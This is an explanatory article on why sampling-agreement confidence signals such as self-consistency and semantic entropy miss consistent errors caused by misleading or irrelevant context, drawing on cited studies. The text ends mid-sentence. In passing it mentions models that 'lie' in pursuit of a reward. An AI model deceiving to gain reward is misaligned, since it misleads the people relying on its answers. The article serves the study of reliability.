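# Why self-consistency and semantic entropy miss systematic errors caused by distractor context

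## What are self-consistency, semantic entropy and distractor context?

Self-consistency and semantic entropy are two ways to judge how far to trust an answer from a large language model. Both involve asking the model the same question several times and checking how well the answers agree. Distractor context is text supplied with the question, such as a web page retrieved by a search tool, that is irrelevant to the answer or suggests a wrong one. A distractor that misleads the model once may mislead it every time, in which case the wrong answers agree with one another.

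### From a prompt to a spread of answers

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Multiplying these step probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer s with tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on:

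P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

A prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the user reads one random draw from it, called a sampled answer. A second draw with a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) may give a different answer, but it comes from the same distribution.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 keep those values at T = 1, but move to about 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Always choosing the most likely token is called greedy decoding. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates at a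 given step, so if the prompt has made a wrong token the most likely, it remains the most likely at any temperature. Users cannot always choose the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message stating that one model accepts only the default value of 1.

### Self-consistency and the vote share

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency more to improve answers than to measure confidence. The method samples several solutions to the same prompt from a model that writes out its reasoning, then keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This vote replaces the single solution produced by greedy decoding. In one of the paper's problems, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question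 is how far he rode between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 with greedy decoding, but two of its sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The vote rests on a hypothesis about errors. Sound reasoning can take many routes but ends at one answer, whereas faulty reasoning, Wang and colleagues supposed, is less likely to end at the same place twice. If that holds, agreement is a sign of correctness. On GSM8K they did find that accuracy rose with the fraction of samples that matched the majority, and they proposed this fraction as an estimate of uncertainty. It is the vote share. For K samples,

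vote share = (number of samples that give the most common answer) / K

so seven matching answers out of ten score 0.7. The price is K answers in place of one. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10, since most of the gain in accuracy comes early. Samples have become dearer since then. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, point out that each extra sample from a reasoning model, one trained to work at length before it answers, means another complete working-out. They allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each.

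### Semantic entropy

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters. With free text it breaks down, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings and the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, got round this by measuring the spread over meanings, in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Group the answers that entail each other. Two answers share a group if each implies the other when read as a reply to the question.
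3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c. The sum is p(c), the probability of that meaning.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

H is zero when every answer falls in one group, and it grows as the probability spreads over more groups. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a question about the capital of France. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

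A second, smaller language model usually does the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, describes a mistake in which the software grouped "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames.

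The best-known version of the method comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which added a "discrete" variant for models whose probabilities are unavailable. This variant sets p(c) to the fraction of samples that fall in group c, so it uses the same counts as vote share if votes are also counted by meaning. The two measures can still differ. If five of ten samples agree, the vote share is 0.5 whether the other five agree on something else or all disagree with one another, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and about 1.50 in the second. When all ten agree, both measures show full agreement, with vote share at its maximum of 1 and entropy at its minimum of 0. Both belong to a family of signals known as sampling agreement.

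### Token probability, verbalized confidence and P(True)

Other signals don't require a vote. One is token probability, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Long answers have lower products because they contain more factors, so researchers often take the geometric mean: for three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. The calculation takes little compute, but it requires token probabilities, which many companies don't release. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, could not compute such a score for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another thread on the OpenAI forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error returned for most of the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Developers in that thread did get some probabilities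 from GPT-5.1.

Verbalized confidence is a confidence level that the model outputs when asked for one. The idea goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which used arithmetic questions followed by lines such as "Confidence: 19%". The confidence level can also be a phrase instead of a number. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for a probability below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for one above 0.9.

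*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), introduced P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability the model gives to "(A)". In a variant that worked better on short answers, the second prompt also lists other answers sampled from the model, labelled as brainstormed ideas. Farquhar and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it a yes-or-no version of the question ten times and measured the share of yes answers. P(True) always involves a second prompt, and its writer chooses whether to repeat the material that accompanied the original question.

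| Signal | Access it needs | Cost beyond one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Text only | Several more full answers |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text only for the discrete variant | Several more full answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few more words, or one more call to the model |
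| P(True) | Token probabilities, or many repeated yes-or-no calls | One short extra call; more if the prompt lists other samples |

OATML puts the total for semantic entropy at roughly ten times the computing of a single plain answer, with about five samples.

### How researchers score a confidence signal

The usual measure of such a signal is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Some papers multiply this number by 100.

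Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three correct answers have vote shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and its two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher vote share in five of them (the exception is 0.5 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If all the samples for the first wrong answer agreed, its vote share would rise from 0.7 to 1, above all three correct answers. The correct answer would then score higher in only three of the six pairs, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5, which is no better than chance on these five questions.

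AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Del and colleagues therefore prefer it for comparing signals on different scales. It does not measure calibration, which is whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### Distractors and lures

A distractor is text in the prompt that is irrelevant to the right answer or points away from it. The specific wrong answer it suggests is called the lure. Distractors often enter through retrieval-augmented generation, where a search step fetches passages and adds them to the prompt. The search sometimes returns irrelevant passages, which can mislead the model. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) instructed models to abstain when a passage did not contain the answer. They found that the higher a search system had ranked an irrelevant passage,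 the more likely the models were to answer anyway.

The mildest kind of distractor context is an off-topic sentence. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, inserted such sentences into school mathematics problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 13 tickets in all, so she needs 8 more. A typical insertion would be that the shoe size of Jeanne's father is 7. This sentence pulls a model only weakly toward a wrong answer. A model that used the 7 in its calculation might answer 15 or 1, but the sentence does not present either number as the answer.

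A true statement about the wrong person or year suggests a much more specific wrong answer, or lure. Amiraz and colleagues pair the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born with a sentence stating that his son Robert Todd Lincoln was born on August 1, 1843. The lure is 1843, but the right answer is 1809. Similarly, a report that France won the football World Cup in 2018 is a distractor for a question about who won in 2022. The lure is France, and the right answer is Argentina.

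A passage can also contain false statements, such as that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1812. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) separates these from outdated facts by classifying a conflict as temporal if each piece of evidence was true at some point in time, and as misinformation if some of it is factually incorrect. These differences affect what one can fairly expect of a model. A model can reject the sentence about Robert Todd Lincoln by reading carefully, since it names someone else, but it needs knowledge from outside the passage to recognize that the 1812 birth date is false.

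### What semantic entropy was built to catch

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked repeatedly what the cancer drug Sotorasib targets. It sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, so sampling several answers reveals the inconsistency.

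Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.698 for P(True). The tests counted all wrong answers as errors, including consistent ones, so Farquhar and colleagues treat the figures as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also withheld the context passages that come with some of the question sets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. The 0.790 average therefore does not measure how well the method works when a supplied passage misleads the model.

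The *Nature* paper on semantic entropy excludes three kinds of consistent error from the method's scope: those caused by misconceptions in the training data, those from models that "lie" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. It says the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". In the University of Oxford's June 2024 announcement, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Sebastian Farquhar said that if a model makes consistent mistakes, the new method "won't catch that".

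These exclusions do not explicitly include misleading text in the prompt, and such text fits the paper's categories awkwardly. An answer that changes when someone adds an irrelevant passage depends on an irrelevant detail, so by the paper's definition it looks rather like a confabulation. But the method varies only the random seed, and the passage stays in the prompt for every sample. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing the question and posing counterfactual scenarios as possible extensions, but leave both to later work.

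## Why can every sampled answer agree and still be wrong?

All the samples for one prompt come from the same distribution, P(answer | question, context). A sampled answer can be wrong because of decoding noise, where the model puts most of its probability on the right answer but happens to produce another. Or the context may have shifted the distribution so that a wrong answer is the likely one. Drawing more samples averages out decoding noise but doesn't correct the shift, because every sample is conditioned on the same context.

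### One problem, four distributions

For example, suppose a shop sells 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and the question is how many it sold in all. The right answer is 27. If the problem adds that five of the apples were smaller than average, the answer is still 27, because small apples count too. But a model that works every number into its calculation may subtract the five and answer 22, which is the lure.

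The first row of the table gives an imagined distribution for the problem without the remark about size. The other three rows show ways the remark might change that distribution. Entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Case | Probabilities | Largest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.90 on 27; 0.05 on each of two others | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Concentrated shift | 0.90 on 22; 0.05 on 27 and on one other | 0.90 | 0.39 |
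| Diffuse shift | 0.40 on 27; 0.15 on each of four others | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Partial shift | 0.55 on 22; 0.45 on 27 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

A user who sees only how well the samples agree cannot tell the clean prompt from the concentrated shift. In both cases, at least eight of ten samples match about 93% of the time, and all ten match about 35% of the time. Under the concentrated shift, the right answer appears at least once in ten samples about 40% of the time, but it looks like the stray errors that the clean prompt produces.

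The diffuse shift makes a single answer wrong 60% of the time, but sampling still helps. The entropy of 1.50 is far above 0.39, so a user who flags high-entropy answers would catch this one. The vote also returns the correct answer, 27, which remains the most common even though most samples are wrong.

With the partial shift, the entropy of 0.69 is still a warning, but voting makes a wrong answer more likely. A single sample is wrong 55% of the time, the majority of 21 samples about 68%, and the majority of 101 samples about 84%. Drawing only a few samples can also hide the warning. Five samples will all agree about 7% of the time, and when they do, they agree on the lure nearly three times in four.

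### The context as a common cause

Condorcet's jury theorem formalizes the intuition that many agreeing voters are unlikely to be wrong. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors' votes are independent, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries rarely meet the second condition. The theorem requires votes to be independent given whether the defendant is guilty, but jurors judge guilt from shared evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. They prove that the probability of a correct majority then converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. *Jury theorems*,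 a later work, concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is "incorrect in almost all real applications".

Samples from a language model fit the jury model closely, with the prompt as the evidence. In the jury model, though, evidence can mislead even a perfectly competent observer, whereas the remark about small apples would fool no careful reader. For sampling, a prompt is misleading if it makes a wrong answer the most likely one for the particular model being sampled.

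Suppose that 80% of the prompts in a collection behave like the clean prompt in the apple example and 20% like the concentrated shift. A single sample is then right 73% of the time, and voting can raise this to at most 80%, however many samples it uses. The chance that ten samples in a row are all wrong is about 12%. If the samples were independent given the truth, each with a 27% chance of error, it would be about two in a million.

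Samples drawn from one prompt are independent of each other given that prompt. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) supports this with an analysis of answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, using 256 samples per problem from each of five separate sessions. If something about a session had pulled its samples together, the model's success rate on a given problem would have varied between sessions by more than chance allows. It hardly did, and the correlation within a problem was about 0.0007. Yet the vote levelled off at 45% of problems correct, although at least one of the 256 samples was right on 88%. Bay and Yearick attribute the plateau to the shape of the answer distribution on each problem, which a better random number generator would not have changed.

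Mistaking independence given the prompt for independence given the truth also affects methods that estimate error rates without an answer key. The Dawid–Skene estimator (1979), a standard example, infers how often each of several raters errs from the pattern of their agreements, assuming that their errors are independent given the true label. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applied it to pairs of language models to estimate a ceiling on how often both would endorse the same falsehood, but for some pairs the measured rate was above the ceiling. The estimator can count agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true, which lowers its estimate of the error rate. Repeated samples from one model have even more in common than answers from two different models, because they share weights as well as the prompt.

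### What more samples do

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer with the largest probability in P, and that answer's vote share converges to its probability. Bay and Yearick explain that when this answer is wrong but the right one has some probability, the chance that the right answer appears among the samples rises toward 1, while the chance that it wins the vote falls toward 0.

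Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most likely answer, and show how fast it works. If the leading answer is wrong and has probability p, and the right answer has probability q, then the chance that a vote over b samples returns the right answer is at most

(1 − (√p − √q)²)^b

For the concentrated shift, p is 0.90 and q is 0.05, so the quantity raised to the power b is about 0.47. With ten samples, the right answer has less than a one in a thousand chance of winning the vote. A near-tie takes many more samples to settle, so the partial shift still gives the right majority 16% of the time with 101 samples. More samples help when the right answer leads. In the diffuse case, a matching bound puts the chance of a wrong vote below 1% at 101 samples.

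Even without distractors, a wrong answer wins the vote often enough to matter. Li and Long drew nine samples for each MATH-500 problem from two small, older models. A wrong answer won on 28.4% of the problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 6.6% of the problems for each model, the right answer was among the nine samples but lost. These rates may be somewhat high because the experiment cut off each solution at 1,024 tokens, which may have left some unfinished. Still, they show why a large vote cannot replace checking some answers against a key.

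### Swapping the right answer and the lure

Semantic entropy also doesn't measure whether answers are correct. In the concentrated shift, the model gives the wrong answer, 22, with probability 0.90 and the correct answer, 27, with probability 0.05. If we swap these probabilities, the model is right 90% of the time, but the entropy is still 0.39. The swap only reorders the terms in the entropy sum, and no term depends on which group of answers is correct.

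The same swap does not change vote share or any score that depends only on how often the samples match one another. It also does not change the token probability of a short answer given without reasoning steps, which would be 0.90 for the model's preferred answer in either case. The argument does not extend to P(True) or verbalized confidence, because they do not depend on these probabilities alone.

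Agreement can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones across a set of questions, provided wrong answers tend to get less probability than right ones. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, express this as an AUROC. With unlimited samples, the AUROC of vote share is the chance that a right leading answer has a higher probability than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. If right leading answers typically have a probability of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.4, the AUROC is close to 1. In a test made up of clean prompts and concentrated shifts from the apple table, every pair ties at 0.90, so the AUROC is 0.5.

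Sampled answers can nearly agree and still be wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a common misconception. Models pick up these misconceptions in training and repeat them confidently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on these questions with five samples each. Entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. The wrong answers were slightly more scattered, but not enough for entropy to be of much use in detecting them. These errors come from the training data, but a lure in the prompt could produce the same pattern on a question that the model would otherwise get right.

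### When agreement does certify an answer

Agreement can guarantee correctness if wrong answers are scattered enough. Khanbayov and Kurban call the errors on a question diffuse at level L if the most common wrong answer has at most 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. With L = 4, for instance, no wrong answer has more than a quarter of that probability.

The guarantee takes three steps:

1. Suppose the model's leading answer is wrong. It is then the most common wrong answer.
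2. By the definition of L, its probability is at most 1/L of the total wrong probability.
3. The total wrong probability is at most 1, so the leading answer has a probability of at most 1/L.

A leading answer with a probability above 1/L must therefore be right. The threshold is 1/2 if the wrong probability spreads evenly over two answers, and 1/3 if it spreads evenly over three. When L = 1, one wrong answer may hold all of the wrong probability. The threshold is then 1, which no probability can exceed, so even unanimous agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

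In the diffuse row of the apple table, the wrong answers have a total probability of 0.60 and the largest has 0.15, so L is 4 and the threshold is 0.25. The leading answer, 27, is above the threshold at 0.40. For the clean prompt, L is 2 and the leading answer's 0.90 is well above the threshold of 0.50. Under the concentrated shift, the lure has 0.90 of a total wrong probability of 0.95, so L is about 1.06 and the lure is below the threshold of about 0.95. Under the partial shift, L is exactly 1.

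Calculating L requires knowing the right answer. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring L on questions with a known key and then applying the threshold to other questions. That is reasonable as long as the errors are distributed the same way in both sets, but a distractor that points to one particular wrong answer would change the distribution. Someone who measured L = 2 on apple problems without distractors and then trusted any answer above 0.50 would accept the wrong answer 22.

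A second difficulty is that the threshold applies to the leading answer's true probability, but a user sees only its share of a few samples. The observed vote share is too high on average because luck helps determine which answer gets the most votes. Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of four answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Two samples match with a probability of 0.34. The vote share is 1 when they match and 0.5 when they do not, so it averages 0.67, although the leading answer has a probability of only 0.5. With eight samples, the excess falls from 0.17 to 0.04. The fraction of all pairs of samples that match does not have this bias, but it estimates a different quantity, the sum of the squared probabilities, which is never larger than the leading answer's probability.

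Khanbayov and Kurban also estimated L for three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, using their answers to redrawn versions of the same charts. On questions where the leading answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, which correspond to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.67. Even those thresholds would be too lenient for about half of the wrong leading answers, whose L was below the median. Between 27% and 31% had an L of exactly 1, so no threshold would have been safe for the whole set. The estimates are coarse, with only eight answers per question, and they concern chart reading, where a model may misread the same bar every time.

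For text, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a related measurement, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. This is 1 if all the wrong answers are the same and 0.5 if they split evenly between two. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two modes using the same weights. The chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across five question sets and two model sizes. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. The multiple-choice figures have a high baseline because errors spread evenly over three wrong options would already match a third of the time. Several of the individual differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence is the consistent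 increase across all ten comparisons.

Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 0.37 to 0.14. This leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct, but the remaining errors agree with one another more often. The prompts contained no distractors, which could make the wrong answers agree even more.

### How irrelevant text moves a model's probabilities

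So far the shift in P has been an assumption. One study has measured it directly, for yes-or-no questions about images. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, gave four vision-language models a picture and a question, first alone and then with an unrelated sentence taken from Wikipedia. In the main condition the sentence followed the question, after a line describing it as a caption "possibly related to the image". For each version they calculated the margin

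m = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which is positive when the model favours "yes" and grows with the strength of the preference. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of "yes", and a margin of 4 to 98%.

The margin with the added sentence turned out to be roughly a straight-line (affine) function of the margin without it:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b

On POPE, a set of questions about whether some object is in the picture, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B had a = 0.55 and b = −1.05. The line accounted for 90% of the variation in the new margins. Because a is below 1, the added sentence weakened the model's preferences in both directions, and because b is negative, it also pushed every answer toward "no".

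On this line, an old margin of 1 becomes −0.50, so the probability of "yes" falls from 73% to 38% and the answer changes to "no". An old margin of 4 becomes 1.15, so the probability of "yes" falls from 98% to 76% and the answer stays the same. The answer changes if the old margin was below about 1.9, which corresponds to an 87% probability of "yes". The measured changes fit this account. When Wang, Yao and colleagues divided the POPE questions into three groups by the strength of the model's original preference, the answer changed on 42.2% of the questions in the weakest group and 0.1% in the strongest.

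If the distortion is that regular, it should be partly reversible. The researchers estimated a and b on some questions, then for the rest subtracted b from the new margins and divided by a. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent. A flip is an answer that differs from the model's answer without the added sentence.

| Measure | POPE | AMBER | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the sentence | 86.1 | 82.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
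| Accuracy with the sentence | 78.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| Accuracy after correction | 84.6 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Flips before correction | 16.6 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 36.3 |
| Flips after correction | 6.1 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 14.8 |

The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy on every set except AMBER, where it recovered about 60%. Values of a and b estimated on POPE also raised accuracy on the other three sets, by 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points. The correction could not have undone random noise, so for this model, much of the effect of the irrelevant sentence was a steady shift in P, which resampling the same prompt would reproduce each time.

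Wang, Yao and colleagues sketch why the relation should be a straight line. A model's attention spreads a fixed total weight over its input tokens, so added tokens take weight away from the image and the question. If the original input keeps a share λ of the weight, the new margin is roughly λ times the old margin plus (1 − λ) times the margin the added text would produce by itself. The first term gives the slope a, and the second gives the constant b. They present this as a motivation for the pattern, not as a full causal explanation.

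The shift they found is closer to the partial row of the apple table than to the concentrated one. A "yes" that flips starts with a margin above zero, so on the POPE line its new margin cannot fall below −1.05, and the probability of "no" is at most about 74%. Repeated samples would still disagree noticeably, but a vote over many of them would usually settle on "no". Text that contradicts the picture had a stronger effect than irrelevant text. On POPE questions whose right answer was "yes", the average margin was 2.10 without added text. It fell to about 0.14 with an irrelevant sentence and to about −0.53 with a sentence stating that the object was absent.

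Several details limit how far these numbers generalize. Placing the added sentence before the question cut the flips on POPE from 16.5% to 3.7%. When the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", the added sentence pushed it toward "True", so the direction of the push depends on the answer words as well as on the text. The straight line was a much worse fit for Qwen2-VL-7B, accounting for only 42% of the variation on MME. The table above takes the sign of the margin as the model's answer, but when LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote out its answers with greedy decoding, the added sentence changed only 2.3% of them on POPE.

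A yes-or-no question also has only one wrong answer, so every error falls on that answer and L is always 1. The study therefore shows that irrelevant text can systematically shift a model's probabilities, but its main results cannot show whether the shifted probability would concentrate on a single lure or spread out when many wrong answers are possible.

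## In question answering, does misleading context make all the samples repeat one wrong answer?

Misleading context often makes the samples repeat one wrong answer when the passage states a false answer to the question. True passages about the wrong year or person mislead models less often, and the misleading passages that a search system returns may barely narrow the range of answers. A direct test would sample many answers to each question with a misleading passage in the prompt, then count how many gave the same wrong answer. Most published experiments either sample repeatedly or record which wrong answer the model gave, but not both.

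### Fifteen samples per question

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025, revised March 2026), Zhou, Medina and Chawla sampled 15 answers per question in each of three conditions: no passage, the correct passage and a misleading passage. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. Both datasets include passages that support the right answer, and the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to produce misleading versions. The main test covered Qwen2.5-7B, Fanar1-9B and Gemma3-12B, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini also graded each answer as right or wrong.

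The main text describes the misleading passages as rewritten versions of the originals, but the prompt in the appendix is for "a short made up context", so some may be cruder than an edited article. According to the appendix, the researchers used this prompt on questions that had been answered correctly and consistently without a passage. Errors on those questions are therefore unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge.

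For each question, Zhou and colleagues calculated the fraction of the 15 samples that were correct. These fractions varied widely without a passage and clustered near 1 with the correct passage. With the misleading passage, they clustered near 0, so nearly every sample was wrong on many questions.

This doesn't show that nearly every sample gave the same wrong answer. If none of the 15 samples was correct, they could all have repeated the lure, made different mistakes or said "I don't know", which the prompt allowed and a right-or-wrong grade would count as wrong. Only the first case would make the lure look trustworthy. Each misleading context probably had a single lure, since the prompt used to generate it asked for text leading to "an incorrect but seemingly correct response", but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many samples repeated it.

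### Uncertainty that shrinks when it should grow

Zhou and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty at each token. Before a model's output becomes a set of probabilities, each candidate token has a raw score called a logit. Following an approach called evidential deep learning, they treat the logits as amounts of evidence. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest logits at some step, the epistemic uncertainty is

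EU = K / [(a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

so it is low when the leading candidates have high logits.

In the paper's example, the question is who the president of the United States is. Without context, Qwen2.5-7B answers "Joe Biden", which was correct when the model was trained. When the context falsely states that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it answers that Oliver Trump is the president. The paper lists five logits for the first token of each answer. They add up to about 107 without context and 145 with the false statement, which gives uncertainties of 5/112 = 0.045 and 5/150 = 0.033. By this measure, the false answer has the lower uncertainty.

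A lower EU does not guarantee that samples agree more. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit would lower EU without changing the samples. In the president example, though, the probabilities also changed. Among the five listed tokens, the leading one goes from about 98% to over 99.99%.

To score whole answers, Zhou and colleagues averaged EU over the ten tokens where it was lowest, the measure they had found most informative of those they tried. They then looked at questions where more than 60% of a model's samples were right without a passage and fewer than 40% were right with the misleading one. On these questions, the distribution of EU became narrower and shifted lower, most of all for Gemma, whereas a useful warning signal would have risen. Fanar's average moved only modestly, but its values also became less spread out.

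The March 2026 revision adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, tested only on Natural Questions. Its uncertainty stayed about the same when the misleading passage turned its correct answers into wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may reflect better calibration, but uncertainty that doesn't rise can't warn of the errors. The comparison includes only questions on which the passage misled the models, so it measures how confident they were once misled but not how often they were misled.

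### The hidden-state probes

In the second half of the study, Zhou and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. They trained probes, which are small logistic-regression classifiers, to predict from these numbers whether an answer was correct. They used 70% of the labelled answers for training and 30% for testing. One version of the probe uses the hidden state of the last token, and another uses the average over several tokens chosen partly by their EU.

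The table gives AUROC scores for Fanar, Qwen and Gemma, in that order. LogTokU is an existing score that multiplies EU by a measure of how evenly the evidence is split between candidate tokens.

| Signal | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.597, 0.591, 0.545 | 0.774, 0.774, 0.806 | 0.757, 0.635, 0.683 |
| P(True) | 0.530, 0.537, 0.598 | 0.672, 0.736, 0.631 | 0.635, 0.664, 0.779 |
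| LogTokU | 0.541, 0.642, 0.489 | 0.683, 0.773, 0.611 | 0.666, 0.565, 0.791 |
| Probe on last token | 0.706, 0.794, 0.728 | 0.739, 0.812, 0.810 | 0.790, 0.703, 0.834 |
| Probe on averaged tokens | 0.734, 0.761, 0.733 | 0.765, 0.786, 0.818 | 0.833, 0.699, 0.786 |

The probes lead clearly on TruthfulQA but only slightly on TriviaQA, where the plain log-probability beats three of the four kinds of probe for Fanar. The averaged row is also favored because Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing tokens and reported the best. LogTokU's score for Gemma on TruthfulQA is in doubt. It is 0.489 in the March 2026 revision but 0.790 in the AAAI-26 conference version, and the higher score would beat every probe in that column except Qwen's last-token probe. Both versions describe the result as strong, which fits only the higher score.

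None of these scores comes from the experiment with misleading passages. Zhou and colleagues motivate the probes with the case where a model relies only on its internal knowledge, and they tested them on three other question sets. Yet they write in the abstract that the probing method "captures these shifts in model behavior", meaning the shifts that context causes. The abstract of their workshop paper, *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025), fits the evidence better because it reports the confident errors and claims no remedy. A probe might well detect an answer copied from a false passage, but this study provides no evidence either way.

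### Are the models just following instructions?

The sampling result is open to a serious objection, because Zhou and colleagues changed the instruction when they added the passage. The prompt with a passage, adapted from Microsoft's Azure documentation, included the line "Answer ONLY with the facts listed in the list of sources below." The prompt without a passage asked only for a direct, concise answer. Some of the agreement among samples therefore comes from following the instruction. A model that followed it perfectly would give the lure in all 15 samples, even if it would have answered correctly without that restriction.

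This objection makes little difference to anyone reading a vote share. The template comes from official guidance for building such systems, and samples that agree on a falsehood because the model followed the prompt look the same as samples that agree for any other reason. But the objection matters for predicting what happens under a less restrictive prompt.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) kept the false passages the same and changed the instructions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote most of the passages as fluent news-style accounts, each supporting one planted answer. Lai and Huang first asked each model the questions without a passage to find out which answers it knew. For questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024 that the model answered correctly without a passage, the table gives the percentage on which it switched to the planted answer. The middle column combines two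 of their published figures.

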